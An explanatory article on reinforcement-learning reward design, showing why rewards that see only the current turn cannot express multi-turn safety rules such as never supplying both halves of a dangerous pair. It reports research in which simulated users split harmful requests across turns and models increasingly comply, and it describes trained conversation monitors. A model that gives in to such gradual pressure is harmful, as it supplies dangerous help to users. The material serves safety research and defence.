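# Expressing multi-turn safety requirements in per-turn reward functions for dialogue models

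## What is a per-turn reward, and what counts as the state of a conversation?

A dialogue model is a language model that talks with a user over several turns, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. The model first learns to predict text. Developers later train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies, a scoring procedure assigns them a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. A per-turn reward is one that the scoring procedure assigns after every reply.

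Many safety requirements, however, concern a whole conversation. For example, two pieces of information, part A and part B, may each be harmless alone but allow anyone who has both to do something dangerous. A user may ask for either or both, in one message or many turns apart, and the model must never supply both in one conversation.

A model that refuses everything would meet this requirement, so the example must also require the model to supply either part on request unless it has already supplied the other. If a user asks for both parts at some point in the conversation, supplying only A and supplying only B are equally good outcomes. Supplying neither is worse, because it leaves a harmless request unanswered, and supplying both is the worst. Whether a per-turn reward can express this ranking depends on how much of the conversation the reward function takes as input.

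### A conversation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning is standardly modeled as a Markov decision process, which *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines by six components. A conversation has all of them. The first two are a set of states and a set of actions. A state is the information available when a reply is due, and an action is a complete reply the model could give. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after a given state and reply. In a conversation, the next state depends mostly on what the user types next. An initial distribution gives the probability of each opening state. The last two components are the reward function R(s, a), which assigns a number to reply a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

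The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each reply in each state. Here the language model is the policy. The return of a conversation is the sum of its rewards, with later ones scaled down:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Training tries to raise J, the average return over all the conversations that the policy and its users might produce.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a penalty of 10 counts in full at the first turn but shrinks to about 6.6 at the fifth. In the two-part example, the harm always arrives with the later part, so delaying that part reduces the penalty. The examples below use γ = 1, which avoids this problem and works as long as conversations end.

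A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state and reply. (*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) also lets it depend on the next state.) "Per-turn" describes when the reward is given, whereas "Markov" describes what it may depend on, which is unclear until we define the state. If the state is the whole transcript so far, a Markov reward can respond to a remark from forty turns ago.

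### Three choices of state

In an example conversation of five turns, the user first asks for part A, and the model supplies it. In the second turn, the user asks the model to convert a recipe from cups to grams. In the third, the user mentions teaching a course on the subject that A belongs to, and the model suggests some reading. The fourth turn is about paint for a garden shed. In the fifth, the user asks for part B.

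| State | What the reward can use at turn five | What it has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Latest exchange | The request for B and the reply to it | Turns one to four, including A |
| Short memory: a window of two turns | The talk about paint, the request for B and the reply | Turns one to three, including A |
| Short memory: a note of which parts the model has supplied | The request for B, the reply, and the fact that A is out | The wording of A, the user's claim to be a teacher |
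| Whole transcript | All five turns | Nothing |

If the state is only the latest exchange, the request for B looks the same whether or not the user asked for A earlier, so the same reply must earn the same reward in both conversations. A Markov reward with this state is a current-turn reward, and a short proof shows that no such reward can express the two-part requirement.

Of the two small memories in the table, the window is enough to detect a user who asks for A and B in quick succession, but not one who chats about recipes in between. The note is enough to detect both users. But someone has to know in advance that the parts are worth recording, and the note is useless for any requirement that depends on the user's claim to be a teacher.

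Using the whole transcript as the state loses no information, and many of the limits proved for smaller states no longer apply. But the number of possible transcripts multiplies with every turn. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) leaves history out of its reward functions partly because rewards that depend on it suffer from this "curse of dimensionality". If there were only a hundred possible turns, a state that held just the latest turn could take a hundred values, and there would be ten billion possible five-turn transcripts. Real turns vary far more than that, so almost no long transcript occurs twice, and a learned reward has to score each one by generalising from others.

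The transcript is also a better choice of state because a Markov decision process assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and the model's reply. This assumption fails if the state is only the latest exchange, since someone who got A ten minutes ago may be much more likely to ask for B next. Putting the whole transcript into the state restores the assumption, because the state then includes anything said earlier that might influence the user.

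Recent work on language models often uses the full history as the state. In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a customer-service model for food delivery and treat each conversation as a turn-level Markov decision process. The state at each turn is the system's instructions followed by all user messages and earlier model outputs. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) do the same for an agent that repairs software, where the state is the task description plus all tool calls and their results so far.

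In practice, the state may not include the whole transcript. *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of multi-turn interaction by Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), notes that language models have finite context windows, so developers may have to truncate a long interaction, summarise it or move parts of it into an external memory. The state is then a shortened record of the conversation, even if it is formally defined as the whole transcript. If a summary drops part A as a minor detail from an hour ago, the state no longer contains enough information to check the two-part requirement.

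### What the policy reads and what the reward reads

In the textbook setting, the policy and the reward function use the same state, but this is often not the case when training a language model. The model usually reads the whole transcript, while the procedure that scores it may use only part of the transcript, or may use information the model never gets.

*Words & Weights* (2026), which studies multi-turn interaction, provides a simple example of a narrower reward. One of its two reward mechanisms is a short program that extracts the final answer from the reply and compares it with a stored correct answer. A match earns +1 and anything else earns −1. The calculation ignores everything the user said earlier, which is fine for checking a sum but means the program could not check a safety requirement about the conversation.

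The training signal in Gao and colleagues' system combines a term that takes the conversation so far as input with a penalty that depends only on the decision in the current turn. For the first term, a second language model uses the cumulative transcript to grade each reply against a list of service principles, giving 0 for a violation, 0.5 for partial adherence and 1 for full adherence. The penalty discourages expensive decisions such as paying compensation. Its size changes during training according to how far average costs exceed the budget, but it does not depend on earlier turns in the same conversation, so a second payment to the same customer carries the same penalty as the first.

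A judge can also have information that the agent lacks. Huang and colleagues use a judge to pick which of the agent's candidate actions go into the training data. That judge receives both the interaction history and the reference solution to the programming task, which the agent has to find for itself. Abel and colleagues allow for this difference in their general setup, where the designer, Alice, may know every detail of the environment, while the learner, Bob, can only interact with it. A safety judge could likewise have a list of dangerous combinations that the dialogue model has never been shown.

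It is harder to say how common narrow rewards are. *SDiaReward* (2026), a reward model for spoken dialogue, scores a candidate final turn given the complete conversation, whereas traditional reward models, according to the paper, score turns in isolation. This contrast probably holds best for speech, where much of the earlier work rated single synthesised utterances. Reward models for text often take the conversation as input. For example, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*) train a clinical counselling model with a reward model that scores the next reply in a multi-turn conversation with a patient, based on the preferences of clinical psychologists.

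Even there, two things are missing. Baldo and colleagues note that most reward models score only the final response and ignore the reasoning the model writes before it. Later turns are also missing from their main experiments, where the model writes one reply to an existing conversation and the return is a single reward. The state includes the whole conversation so far, so this reward could penalise supplying B after A, but it would give no credit for handling turn one in a way that makes turn five go better. They also run a version in which the model holds several turns with a simulated user.

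A reward's input determines what the reward can express. If the reward depends only on the latest exchange and the model's reply, a model with a perfect memory of the conversation gains nothing from it. From here on, "state" means the information the reward may depend on, even if the model reads more.

Subramani and colleagues consider only stationary policies, which choose a reply from the current state alone. A language model that reads the whole transcript under a current-turn reward is not stationary, because its replies also depend on history outside the state. They report that many of their results, but not all, carry over to such policies, so it is worth checking which kind a given theorem covers.

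### Three senses of "express"

Suppose the state is settled. When does a reward express a requirement? Researchers use at least three answers, and they give very different verdicts.

The most lenient asks only that the desired policy be optimal, so that no other policy has a higher average return. Skalse and Abate show that this is nearly always possible. Pick any policy that is stationary and deterministic, meaning that it gives one fixed reply in each state. Now pay 0 whenever the model gives that reply and −1 whenever it gives any other. The chosen policy earns 0 in every conversation, no policy can earn more, and the job is done. (The word "deterministic" is needed. No Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy.)

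For the two-part example, this construction works if the state is the whole transcript, because the state then determines the right response to a request for B. If the state is only the latest exchange, no policy is suitable, because the right response depends on something outside the state. Even where the construction works, it is of little use, because whoever writes the reward must already know the right reply to every possible transcript, which is what the training was supposed to produce. Abel and colleagues generalise the single desired policy to a set of acceptable policies, all of which must be optimal while every other policy is suboptimal. This change creates some requirements that no Markov reward can meet.

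A more demanding sense requires the reward to rank all policies correctly, meaning that J is higher for one policy than for another exactly when the requirement ranks it higher. Skalse and Abate adopt this version, as do Subramani and colleagues, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy. The reward therefore needs to rank imperfect policies correctly too.

Suppose two flawed models are scored with the 0 or −1 reward above, with the whole transcript as the state. One supplies B after A in one conversation out of a hundred and is otherwise perfect. The other never does so, but refuses one innocent question in every conversation. Their average returns are −0.01 and −1, so the dangerous model scores much higher. If the penalty for supplying B after A is raised to 1,000, the averages become −10 and −1, which reverses the order. Both versions of the reward have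 the same optimal policy, so the choice between them would make no difference if training reached that optimum. Training doesn't reach it, so the choice may decide which of the two flawed models the developer ends up with.

Abel and colleagues make a similar point with a toy grid that contains a goal square and a fire. The instruction "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" describes the best behaviour but does not distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that never leaves the start.

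The remaining sense applies to transcripts and requires that the returns of complete conversations rank them correctly. Abel and colleagues define this for trajectories of a fixed length and allow a partial ranking, so the designer can leave some pairs uncompared. This sense suits the two-part example well because the four outcomes listed at the start are already a ranking of transcripts.

Ranking transcripts correctly does not guarantee ranking policies correctly, so this is not the strongest of the three, even though it constrains every conversation. Suppose one reward gives a bad, a middling and a good transcript returns of 0, 1 and 2, and another gives them 0, 1 and 10. Both rewards put the transcripts in the same order. One policy always produces the middling transcript, and a second produces the bad or the good one with equal probability. Under the first reward, both policies have an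 expected return of 1. Under the second reward, the first policy's expected return is still 1, but the second policy's is 5. The ranking in the two-part example is incomplete in the same way. It places supplying both parts below supplying neither, but it doesn't determine how many unanswered harmless requests would be as bad as one completed pair.

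## Which safety requirements span several turns, and how are they stated exactly?

A model that refuses a harmful request in one message may still help with it over several. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) measured this difference in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*. They took harmful requests from existing safety tests and kept or rewrote those that met three conditions: the user would need more help than a web search offers, the result would be usable rather than background information, and the work would fall naturally into at least three stages. A language model expanded each request into a plan of about four steps, and another model played the user, following the plan and reacting to the replies. For comparison, the researchers also gave the models being tested each whole request in a single message.

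The table shows how often three models produced harmful content in 132 test scenarios. The last two columns show results with a monitor that Guo and colleagues trained to reduce harmful content.

| Model | Harmful, one message | Harmful, several turns | Harmful, several turns with monitor | Harmless requests refused, without and with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.85% | 86.36% | 9.85% | 8.90%, 11.64% |
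| Qwen3-4B | 0.76% | 42.42% | 0.76% | 21.23%, 21.92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.00% | 14.39% | 0.76% | 12.33%, 15.07% |

Longer conversations give a model more chances to fail, but that explains only part of the gap. If each of four turns had an independent 9.85% risk, about 34% of Llama's conversations would contain a harmful reply, compared with the observed 86%. Much of the remaining gap is probably because the single message states the whole goal openly, which makes it easier to refuse. The users were simulated and all three models are small, so the rates may differ for real users or the largest models of 2026.

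The monitor, TrajSafe, is a separate small language model. Before each reply it reads the whole conversation and either stays silent or sends the assistant an instruction, such as to ask about the user's purpose, leave out some details or refuse. Guo and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning with one reward per conversation:

R = 0.5(1 − h) + 0.5s

Here h is a classifier's harmfulness score for the conversation, between 0 and 1, and s measures how sensibly the monitor intervened. If the user's goal is harmful, s is 1 for one or two interventions, drops by 0.3 for each further one, and is 0 if the monitor never intervened. If the goal is harmless, s is 1 when the monitor never intervened and at most 0.3 otherwise. The reward function takes the kind of goal as an input, but the monitor has to infer it.

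Existing safety classifiers did worse, even though they also received the full history. The one that reduced harm most on Llama still let through 29.55% of the harmful conversations, and with it in place the assistant refused 55.48% of the harmless requests. So giving a safeguard the whole transcript doesn't guarantee that it will work well.

### Replies that get worse and replies that add up

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, followed conversations for much longer. A second copy of the tested model played a user who kept pursuing one harmful goal, and a classifier labelled every reply safe or unsafe. Across three open-weight models and two goals, 85–100% of first replies were safe. The share fell to 38–61% by the sixth reply and 15–44% by the fifty-first. (They number single messages, so their "depth 101" is the fifty-first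 turn.)

The classifier rated a growing share of the simulated user's messages as safe while the replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the replies depend on the conversation history, and that the user did not simply become more aggressive. Salmani and Lewis caution that a message can look harmless and still refer back to the harmful goal.

Other benchmarks show similar failures in particular fields. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which covers medical ethics in Japanese and has about 50,000 generated conversations, includes an example in which the first reply scores 10 out of 10 for safety and the third scores 1. In the case studies of *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), where users ask about an image, models answer the early harmless questions well but fail to adjust when the risk grows. Even after a good refusal, a model may ignore the intent the user revealed earlier and treat a later message as an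 ordinary question about sports science.

This can also happen when the user isn't hostile. Cheng, Kang and Jiang (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, tested three leading models in long mental-health dialogues and argue that attempts at comfort and empathy gradually lead a model past its limits. But problems can appear early. In the simulated crises of *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), 54.8% of harmful responses came in the first two stages, when users expressed their distress only indirectly.

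OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, yet give an answer that breaks its safeguards many messages later. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that new training improved safe responses in long test conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It does not give the underlying rates, so it is unclear how many unsafe responses remain. Anthropic reports single-turn and multi-turn safety tests separately, and added a multi-turn suite on election integrity for Claude Opus 5. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in the conversation than its predecessors did.

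Most of this evidence mixes two problems that affect reward design very differently. In the first, a late reply is harmful by itself, as when a model gives in to a persistent user. A current-turn reward can penalise that reply if the latest exchange is enough to recognise the harm. In the second, every reply is acceptable alone but the combination is harmful, as with parts A and B. Guo and colleagues count conversations in which the assistant produces harmful content, so their figures don't separate the two.

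*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) uses the term conversational risk accumulation for harm that comes from the combination of turns. A conversation meets the definition if the whole conversation violates a policy, a risk score based on the current turn alone stays below a threshold at every turn, and a score that also uses earlier turns crosses its own threshold. In the terms used here, the state is the latest exchange for the first score and the whole transcript for the second. The definition depends on the scorers, because a stricter single-turn score might flag one of the replies, and the same conversation would then no longer count.

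One list of multi-turn safety problems has five types: forbidden instructions given in fragments, personal details that add up to a profile, refusals that weaken over several turns, drift in the goal of the conversation, and misleading earlier text that shapes later replies.

To test detectors, Mishra and colleagues built 1,200 eight-turn conversations, half harmful and half harmless, on matching topics. The equal length matters because a detector could get a perfect score on an older benchmark just by counting user messages. In the version they examined, every harmful conversation had three and every harmless one had one.

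The proposed framework tracks how far the topic has moved, how much the model has disclosed about each person or organisation, and whether refusals are becoming rarer. A fixed weighted sum of these signals separated harmful from harmless conversations poorly, scoring about 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A small neural network that used the signals scored 0.919 on conversations with human-written attacks after training only on synthetic ones. But Qwen3Guard, an existing safety classifier, scored 0.997 on the same conversations without using the framework. The problem definition is therefore more useful here than the proposed detector.

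### From a conversation to tracked facts

To state a requirement exactly, a designer first has to decide which facts about each turn it may mention. A tracked fact is a yes-or-no statement about a turn, such as "the user asks for part B" or "the reply supplies part B". Logicians call it an atomic proposition. A conversation then becomes a sequence of sets, one for each turn, containing the facts that are true there. If *a* means "this reply supplies part A" and *b* means "this reply supplies part B", the five-turn example becomes

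{a}, { }, { }, { }, {b}

with the recipe, the course and the garden shed all gone.

*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 such facts to detect harmful conversations. Six describe the user's message, seven describe the reply and two describe the history. The system tracks separately whether the user has a harmful goal, whether they ask how to carry it out, whether the reply has substance, whether it gives procedural detail and whether it effectively refuses. This avoids facts that already contain the verdict, such as "the model gave harmful help". A rule then defines which combinations are violations, so a reviewer can see exactly why the system raised an alarm.

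One of the two history facts records whether an earlier turn established the goal the user now refers to. It is technically a yes-or-no fact about the current turn, but the latest exchange alone is not enough to determine it. A reward that uses it relies on memory of earlier turns, so it is no longer a current-turn reward.

### Saying "always", "until" and "since"

Linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) combines tracked facts into statements about a conversation that ends. It has the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), as well as operators that refer to later turns, each with a counterpart for earlier turns. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any statement, and the usual abbreviations are in brackets.

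| Looking forward | True at a turn if | Looking back | True at a turn if |
|---|---|---|---|
| next φ (X) | there is a following turn and φ is true there | previously φ (Y) | there is a preceding turn and φ was true there |
| always φ (G) | φ is true now and at every later turn | always so far φ (H) | φ is true now and was true at every earlier turn |
| eventually φ (F) | φ is true now or at some later turn | once φ (O) | φ is true now or was true at some earlier turn |
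| φ until ψ (U) | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every turn before that | φ since ψ (S) | ψ is true now or was true earlier, and φ has been true at every turn after that |

A conversation meets a requirement if the formula is true at its first turn. "Never supply both parts" becomes

¬(eventually a ∧ eventually b)

which is false for the example above. One of the rules in *SpecGuard* has the form "eventually (p ∧ next q)", where p means that the user pursues a harmful goal and q means that the user asks the model to continue and gets substantive help. A program can compile any LTLf formula into a finite-state machine that checks a conversation turn by turn.

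The backward-looking operators are more convenient for rewards, because the reward for a reply can depend only on what has happened so far. *Rewarding Behaviors*, by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, builds reward functions from them. The designer writes backward-looking formulas and attaches a number to each. The reward at each turn is the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true at that turn.

Suppose the designer attaches −3 to the formula "once a ∧ once b". The formula becomes true when the model completes the pair, but it then stays true. If this happens at turn five of a ten-turn conversation, the model pays the penalty six times and loses 18 points, six of which it would have avoided if the user had left two turns earlier. Bacchus and colleagues solve this for goals by rewarding only the first turn at which the goal is achieved, and the same idea works here. Write *both* for "once a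 ∧ once b", and attach the −3 to

both ∧ ¬previously both

which is true only at the turn that completes the pair. Similarly, write *either* for "once a ∨ once b" and attach +1 to "either ∧ ¬previously either". For a user who asks for both parts, supplying one part now earns 1, supplying neither earns 0 and supplying both earns −2. That is the ranking in the two-part example, but the reward has to know whether "once a" is true, so its state must contain at least a note of which parts are out.

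### Ten types of requirement

The table below states ten common types of requirement exactly. The names in the formulas stand for tracked facts. For example, *crisis* means that the user discloses a crisis in this turn, and *careful* means that the reply is careful. The last column lists what to examine to determine whether each requirement holds.

| Requirement | Example | Exact statement | Concerns |
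|---|---|---|---|
| Never do X | The model never gives out a private person's home address. | always ¬x | One transcript |
| Never both A and B | The model never supplies both parts of the dangerous pair. | ¬(eventually a ∧ eventually b) | One transcript |
| Careful replies from a crisis until its resolution | A user mentions suicidal thoughts, then asks about homework. The replies stay careful until the user is safe. | always ((¬resolved since crisis) → careful) | One transcript |
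| Answer within k turns (here k = 2) | A user asks whether two medicines are safe together. The model may ask about doses first, but must answer within two further turns. | always (question → (answer ∨ next answer ∨ next next answer)) | One transcript |
| At most k occurrences (here k = 2) | The model recommends its maker's paid plan at most twice. | ¬eventually (x ∧ next eventually (x ∧ next eventually x)) | One transcript |
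| Keep a standing instruction until the user revokes it | A user recovering from an eating disorder asks the model not to mention calories. | always ((¬revoked since instructed) → complies) | One transcript |
| Keep total severity below a limit | Each reply about a neighbour gets a severity from 0 to 5 for the details it reveals. The total must stay below 10. | s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ < 10 | One transcript |
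| The user can always still reach a human | A customer can get out of an automated support chat at any point. | From every point a conversation can reach, some possible continuation leads to a human | What remains possible |
| Failure rate below a threshold | Fewer than one conversation in 10,000 contains both parts. | P(the transcript contains both a and b) < 0.0001 | Many conversations |
| Like users get like answers | Anna and Ahmed ask the same question about a medicine. | If two transcripts differ only in an irrelevant detail, each reply has nearly the same probability after both | Many conversations |

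The crisis requirement is better written with "since" than with "until", because a conversation can end before the crisis is resolved. The "since" version requires careful replies only while the crisis is open. It also rules out the failure that OpenAI described, where the first response to a mention of suicide is right and a much later one is wrong. The more obvious version, "always (crisis → (careful until resolved))", requires the crisis to be resolved at some point, so if a user closes the window while still in distress, the model has violated the requirement even if every reply was careful.

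Deadlines raise the same difficulty. In the medicine example, the formula is false if the user leaves one turn after asking, because "next" is false at the last turn. A designer who thinks this is unfair can count a violation only when two further turns have passed without an answer. The strict version encourages the model to answer at once in case the user leaves, while the lenient version lets it ask more questions first.

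Standing instructions have the same logical form as the crisis requirement, and models often fail to follow them. Guo and colleagues ran an existing test of whether models retain instructions over several turns. Llama-3.1-8B scored 24.6% and Qwen3-4B scored 49.3%, while a version of Qwen3-4B with extra reinforcement learning for safety scored 29.0%. The drop comes from a single pair of models, but it suggests that training a model to meet one requirement in the table can make it worse at meeting another.

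The limit on total severity is the only one-transcript requirement in the table that uses numbers instead of tracked facts. With a few fixed severity levels, a very long LTLf formula could list every permitted combination, but the sum is much easier to read. The sum assumes that harms add up, which isn't always true. In the information score of Mishra and colleagues, if all details about a person carry equal weight, revealing half of the profile scores 0.125 and revealing all of it scores 1, so the second half adds seven times as much as the first. A designer can still use a running total if each reply's severity depends on what the model has already revealed.

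All of these formulas treat one conversation as the transcript, so giving a user part A today and part B in a new chat tomorrow does not violate "never both". One remedy is to join a user's chats into a single sequence and apply the same formula to it. OpenAI has taken a smaller step for suicide, self-harm and harm to others by letting ChatGPT keep short safety notes from earlier chats for a limited time. If the notes contain the relevant facts, a requirement that spans chats can be stated over just the current chat and the notes.

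### Requirements that one transcript cannot settle

Joining chats together does not help with the last three rows. Imagine two customer-service systems that produce the same conversation about a late parcel, in which the customer never asks for a human. If the customer had asked, one system would have transferred them and the other would have repeated the same menu. Only the first system meets the requirement that the user can always reach a human, but any score computed from the transcript would be the same for both.

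A designer could replace the requirement that a human always be reachable with a requirement on transcripts, such as "whenever the user asks for a human, the transfer happens within two turns". If every possible conversation meets the new requirement and the user can always ask, then a human is always reachable. The new requirement is stricter, and probably closer to what most people want. The original only requires that a transfer be possible, so it is satisfied even if one request in a thousand leads to a transfer.

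A failure rate is measured over many conversations, even when each failure occurs within a single one. One transcript with both A and B violates "never both", but it doesn't show that the failure rate exceeds one in 10,000. Even if a test on the scale of the harm amplification study found no failures in 132 independent conversations, the true rate could still be about 2%, roughly 200 times the limit in the table.

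Checking for like treatment requires comparing conversations. Suppose the model fully answers Anna's question about the medicine but tells Ahmed, who asks the same question, to see a pharmacist. Either reply might be acceptable for both users, so the problem is visible only when the two conversations are compared. One such pair is weak evidence, because the model's replies are partly random. A tester has to ask the same question many times under each name and compare how often each kind of answer appears.

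## What can a reward express if it sees only the current turn?

A current-turn reward, whose state is only the latest exchange, can penalise any fault that someone could recognise from that exchange. To enforce "never give out a private person's home address", a developer can assign −1 to each reply that contains such an address and 0 to every other reply. Without discounting, a conversation of any length then has a return of 0 if it contains no leak and a negative return if it contains at least one.

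A reward that sees only the current turn can penalize many harmful replies, such as those that describe a fatal dose as safe or give complete instructions for a weapon, because they are harmful in any context. It can also penalize an openly harmful reply that a persistent user extracts late in a long conversation. Ignoring the earlier turns may even help in that case, because the story that persuaded the model can't influence the score.

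The trouble starts when the right reply to a message depends on what came before it.

### The proof for the two-part example

A user asks for part A and, some turns later, for part B. Let g₁ be the reward for giving part A and d₁ the reward for declining to give it. Let g₂ and d₂ be the corresponding rewards for part B. The rest of the conversation is identical in all four cases, so the table leaves out its rewards.

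| Replies to the two requests | Return | Place in the required ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Give A, decline B | g₁ + d₂ | Joint best |
| Decline A, give B | d₁ + g₂ | Joint best |
| Decline both | d₁ + d₂ | Worse |
| Give both | g₁ + g₂ | Worst |

The first two returns add up to g₁ + d₁ + g₂ + d₂, and so do the last two. The requirement needs each of the first two to be higher than each of the last two, which is impossible if their sums are equal, so no current-turn reward can express it. Discounting doesn't change this, because it multiplies g₂ and d₂ by the same factor in every row and the sums stay equal.

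In practice the result is worse than a tie. Most people who ask for one part will never ask for the other, and the model should help them, so g₁ must be larger than d₁ and g₂ larger than d₂. But then g₁ + g₂ is the largest return in the table, even though helping the same person with both parts is the worst outcome.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) derives the general rule behind this. If returns are plain sums of Markov rewards, then improving both halves of a conversation always improves the whole. That rule fails when two pieces of information are each harmless but become dangerous in combination.

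### What the failure costs in 1,000 conversations

The table compares three models on 1,000 hypothetical conversations. In 475 of them the user asks only for part A, in 475 only for part B, and in 50 for A and later for B. A refusal is needless if giving the user that part would have been safe.

| Model | Completed pairs | Needless refusals | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives either part to anyone | 50 | 0 | 525g₁ + 525g₂ |
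| Always refuses B | 0 | 475 | 525g₁ + 525d₂ |
| Gives B unless it has already given A | 0 | 0 | 525g₁ + 475g₂ + 50d₂ |

The third model is clearly the best, but its return is a weighted average of the other two models' returns, with weights of about 90% and 10%. An average can't exceed all the numbers being averaged, so whatever values the developer chooses for g₂ and d₂, one of the two worse models always scores at least as high as the third. If g₂ equals d₂, all three models tie, so the reward doesn't favor any of them in training.

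A model that remembers supplying A still gains nothing by acting on the memory. If the state also contained one bit that recorded whether a part was already out, the reward could penalise giving B in just the 50 conversations where it does harm, and the third model would score highest. (One bit is enough here because nobody asks for the same part twice.)

Without that bit, the developer has to choose between the two kinds of error. Always refusing B prevents 50 completed pairs but causes 475 needless refusals, or 9.5 for each pair prevented. A developer who thinks a completed pair is worse than 9.5 needless refusals should refuse B to everyone, and one who doesn't should give it to everyone. The rarer the combination, the more needless refusals it takes to prevent each pair. If only 5 users in 1,000 asked for both parts and the rest were evenly split, it would take 99.5.

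### Ten violations or one, early or late

A current-turn reward can rank imperfect models wrongly even when the fault is visible in a single exchange. Suppose one model leaks ten home addresses in 10% of its conversations, while a second leaks one address in 50% of its conversations. With a penalty of 1 per leak, their average returns are −1 and −0.5. The second model scores better, although it fails in five times as many conversations. Raising the penalty doesn't change the order, because it multiplies both averages by the same number.

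Counting every violation is sometimes appropriate. If each leaked address exposes a different person, the developer should probably care about the number of leaks. But a requirement such as "fewer than one conversation in 10,000 contains a violation" concerns the chance of at least one violation, and the average return measures the expected number. To measure that chance, the reward would have to penalise only the first violation in each conversation, and the latest exchange doesn't show whether a violation is the first.

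The two quantities are related, though. If a conversation has at most n turns and each turn counts as at most one violation, then

chance of any violation ≤ expected number of violations ≤ n × chance of any violation

So a developer who gets the expected number of violations below one in 10,000 has also met the limit on failing conversations. The inequality is less useful for comparing two models. The model with more expected violations is certain to fail in more conversations only if its expected number is more than n times the other's, which for conversations of fifty turns means more than fifty times.

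A developer can also end each training conversation at its first violation, which makes the two quantities equal. The reward function still uses only the latest exchange, but the training program now accounts for the earlier ones, because it continues a conversation only if no violation has occurred. However, the model gets no practice at recovering from a bad reply.

Discounting causes a different error. With γ = 0.9, a violation at turn 20 has a weight of 0.9¹⁹, or about 14% of the weight of the same violation at turn 1. Suppose each leak of an address has a reward of −1. A model that leaks one at turn 20 of every conversation would have an average return of about −0.135, while a model that leaks one only at turn 1 of every seventh conversation would average about −0.143. The first model would score slightly higher, even though it leaks an address in every conversation.

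With γ = 0.9, the weight at turn 51 is about 0.5%. In the long adversarial conversations of Salmani and Lewis, most replies were unsafe by then, so this discount factor would give almost no weight to the turns where the model most needs correcting. With γ = 0.99, the weight at turn 51 is about 61%. In principle, a developer could keep γ = 0.9 and make late penalties larger to compensate, but the reward would depend on the turn number, which isn't part of the latest exchange.

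### Which tasks have a Markov reward at all?

The two-part example is an instance of a more general theorem. Abel and colleagues studied environments with finitely many states and actions, where the state can be anything fixed in advance. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of transcripts of a fixed length. For each kind, they proved that there is an environment with a task that no Markov reward can express.

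One small example proves all three cases. It has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that choose each action in exactly one state. If the states are requests for A and B and the actions are "give" and "decline", a user who asks for both parts must get exactly one. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes "always give" and "always decline" optimal. Abel and colleagues add that no reward can express this example, whatever the discount factor or transition probabilities. In a conversation, those probabilities describe how users respond to replies, so the problem remains however users behave.

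Another example from the same paper is a robot on a grid that may move in any direction at first but must then always move in the same one. The state is the robot's location, so the reward can't depend on which way it moved before. A dialogue model faces a similar requirement if it may give doses of a liquid medicine in either milligrams or millilitres but must not switch between them, because a patient could confuse the numbers. If both units get the same reward at every turn, switching between them gets the same total reward as keeping to one. The developer can avoid this by arbitrarily picking milligrams and penalising millilitres, since a single policy is easy to reward. This has almost no downside for doses, but in the two-part example it means always refusing B, which leads to the 475 needless refusals.

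#### Is "never both" easier without the duty to help?

Suppose the developer drops the duty to help and only wants the model never to supply both parts. For a user who asks once for each, three outcomes are acceptable (A alone, B alone, neither) and supplying both is not. Abel and colleagues show that whether a Markov reward can express such a task depends on what "acceptable" means. Under their strict criterion, all acceptable policies must tie for the highest return. A Markov reward can't do this here, because any reward that makes the three acceptable policies tie gives the fourth the same return. Under their looser criterion, acceptable policies may have different returns as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable one.

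A penalty of 1 for each part supplied satisfies the looser criterion. The return is 0 for supplying neither part, −1 for supplying one, and −2 for supplying both. However, the model that maximizes this return refuses everything.

Even this partial success depends on each user asking for a part only once. Without discounting, giving A twice has a return of 2g₁ and giving B twice has a return of 2g₂, and both are harmless. Giving one of each is dangerous, but its return of g₁ + g₂ is halfway between the other two, so it can't be lower than both. Therefore no choice of penalties separates the harmless transcripts from the dangerous ones, even if the developer doesn't care how often the model refuses.

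#### An algorithm that finds the reward or rules it out

Abel and colleagues also give a way to check any particular task. It relies on the fact that a policy's average return is a weighted sum of the rewards:

J(π) = Σ ρ_π(s, a) R(s, a)

Here ρ_π(s, a) is the expected number of times that the policy π gives reply a in state s, with later occurrences discounted. The environment and the policy determine these weights, so only the rewards are unknown. "This policy must beat that one" then becomes a linear inequality, and a standard technique called linear programming can solve a whole list of them at once. For a set of acceptable policies under the strict criterion, the algorithm has four steps:

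1. List every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state. These are the neighbours.
2. Calculate the weights ρ for all the acceptable policies and all the neighbours.
3. Look for rewards that give all acceptable policies the same average return and make it higher than every neighbour's by a margin ε, with ε as large as possible.
4. If ε is positive, output the rewards. Otherwise, report that no suitable reward exists.

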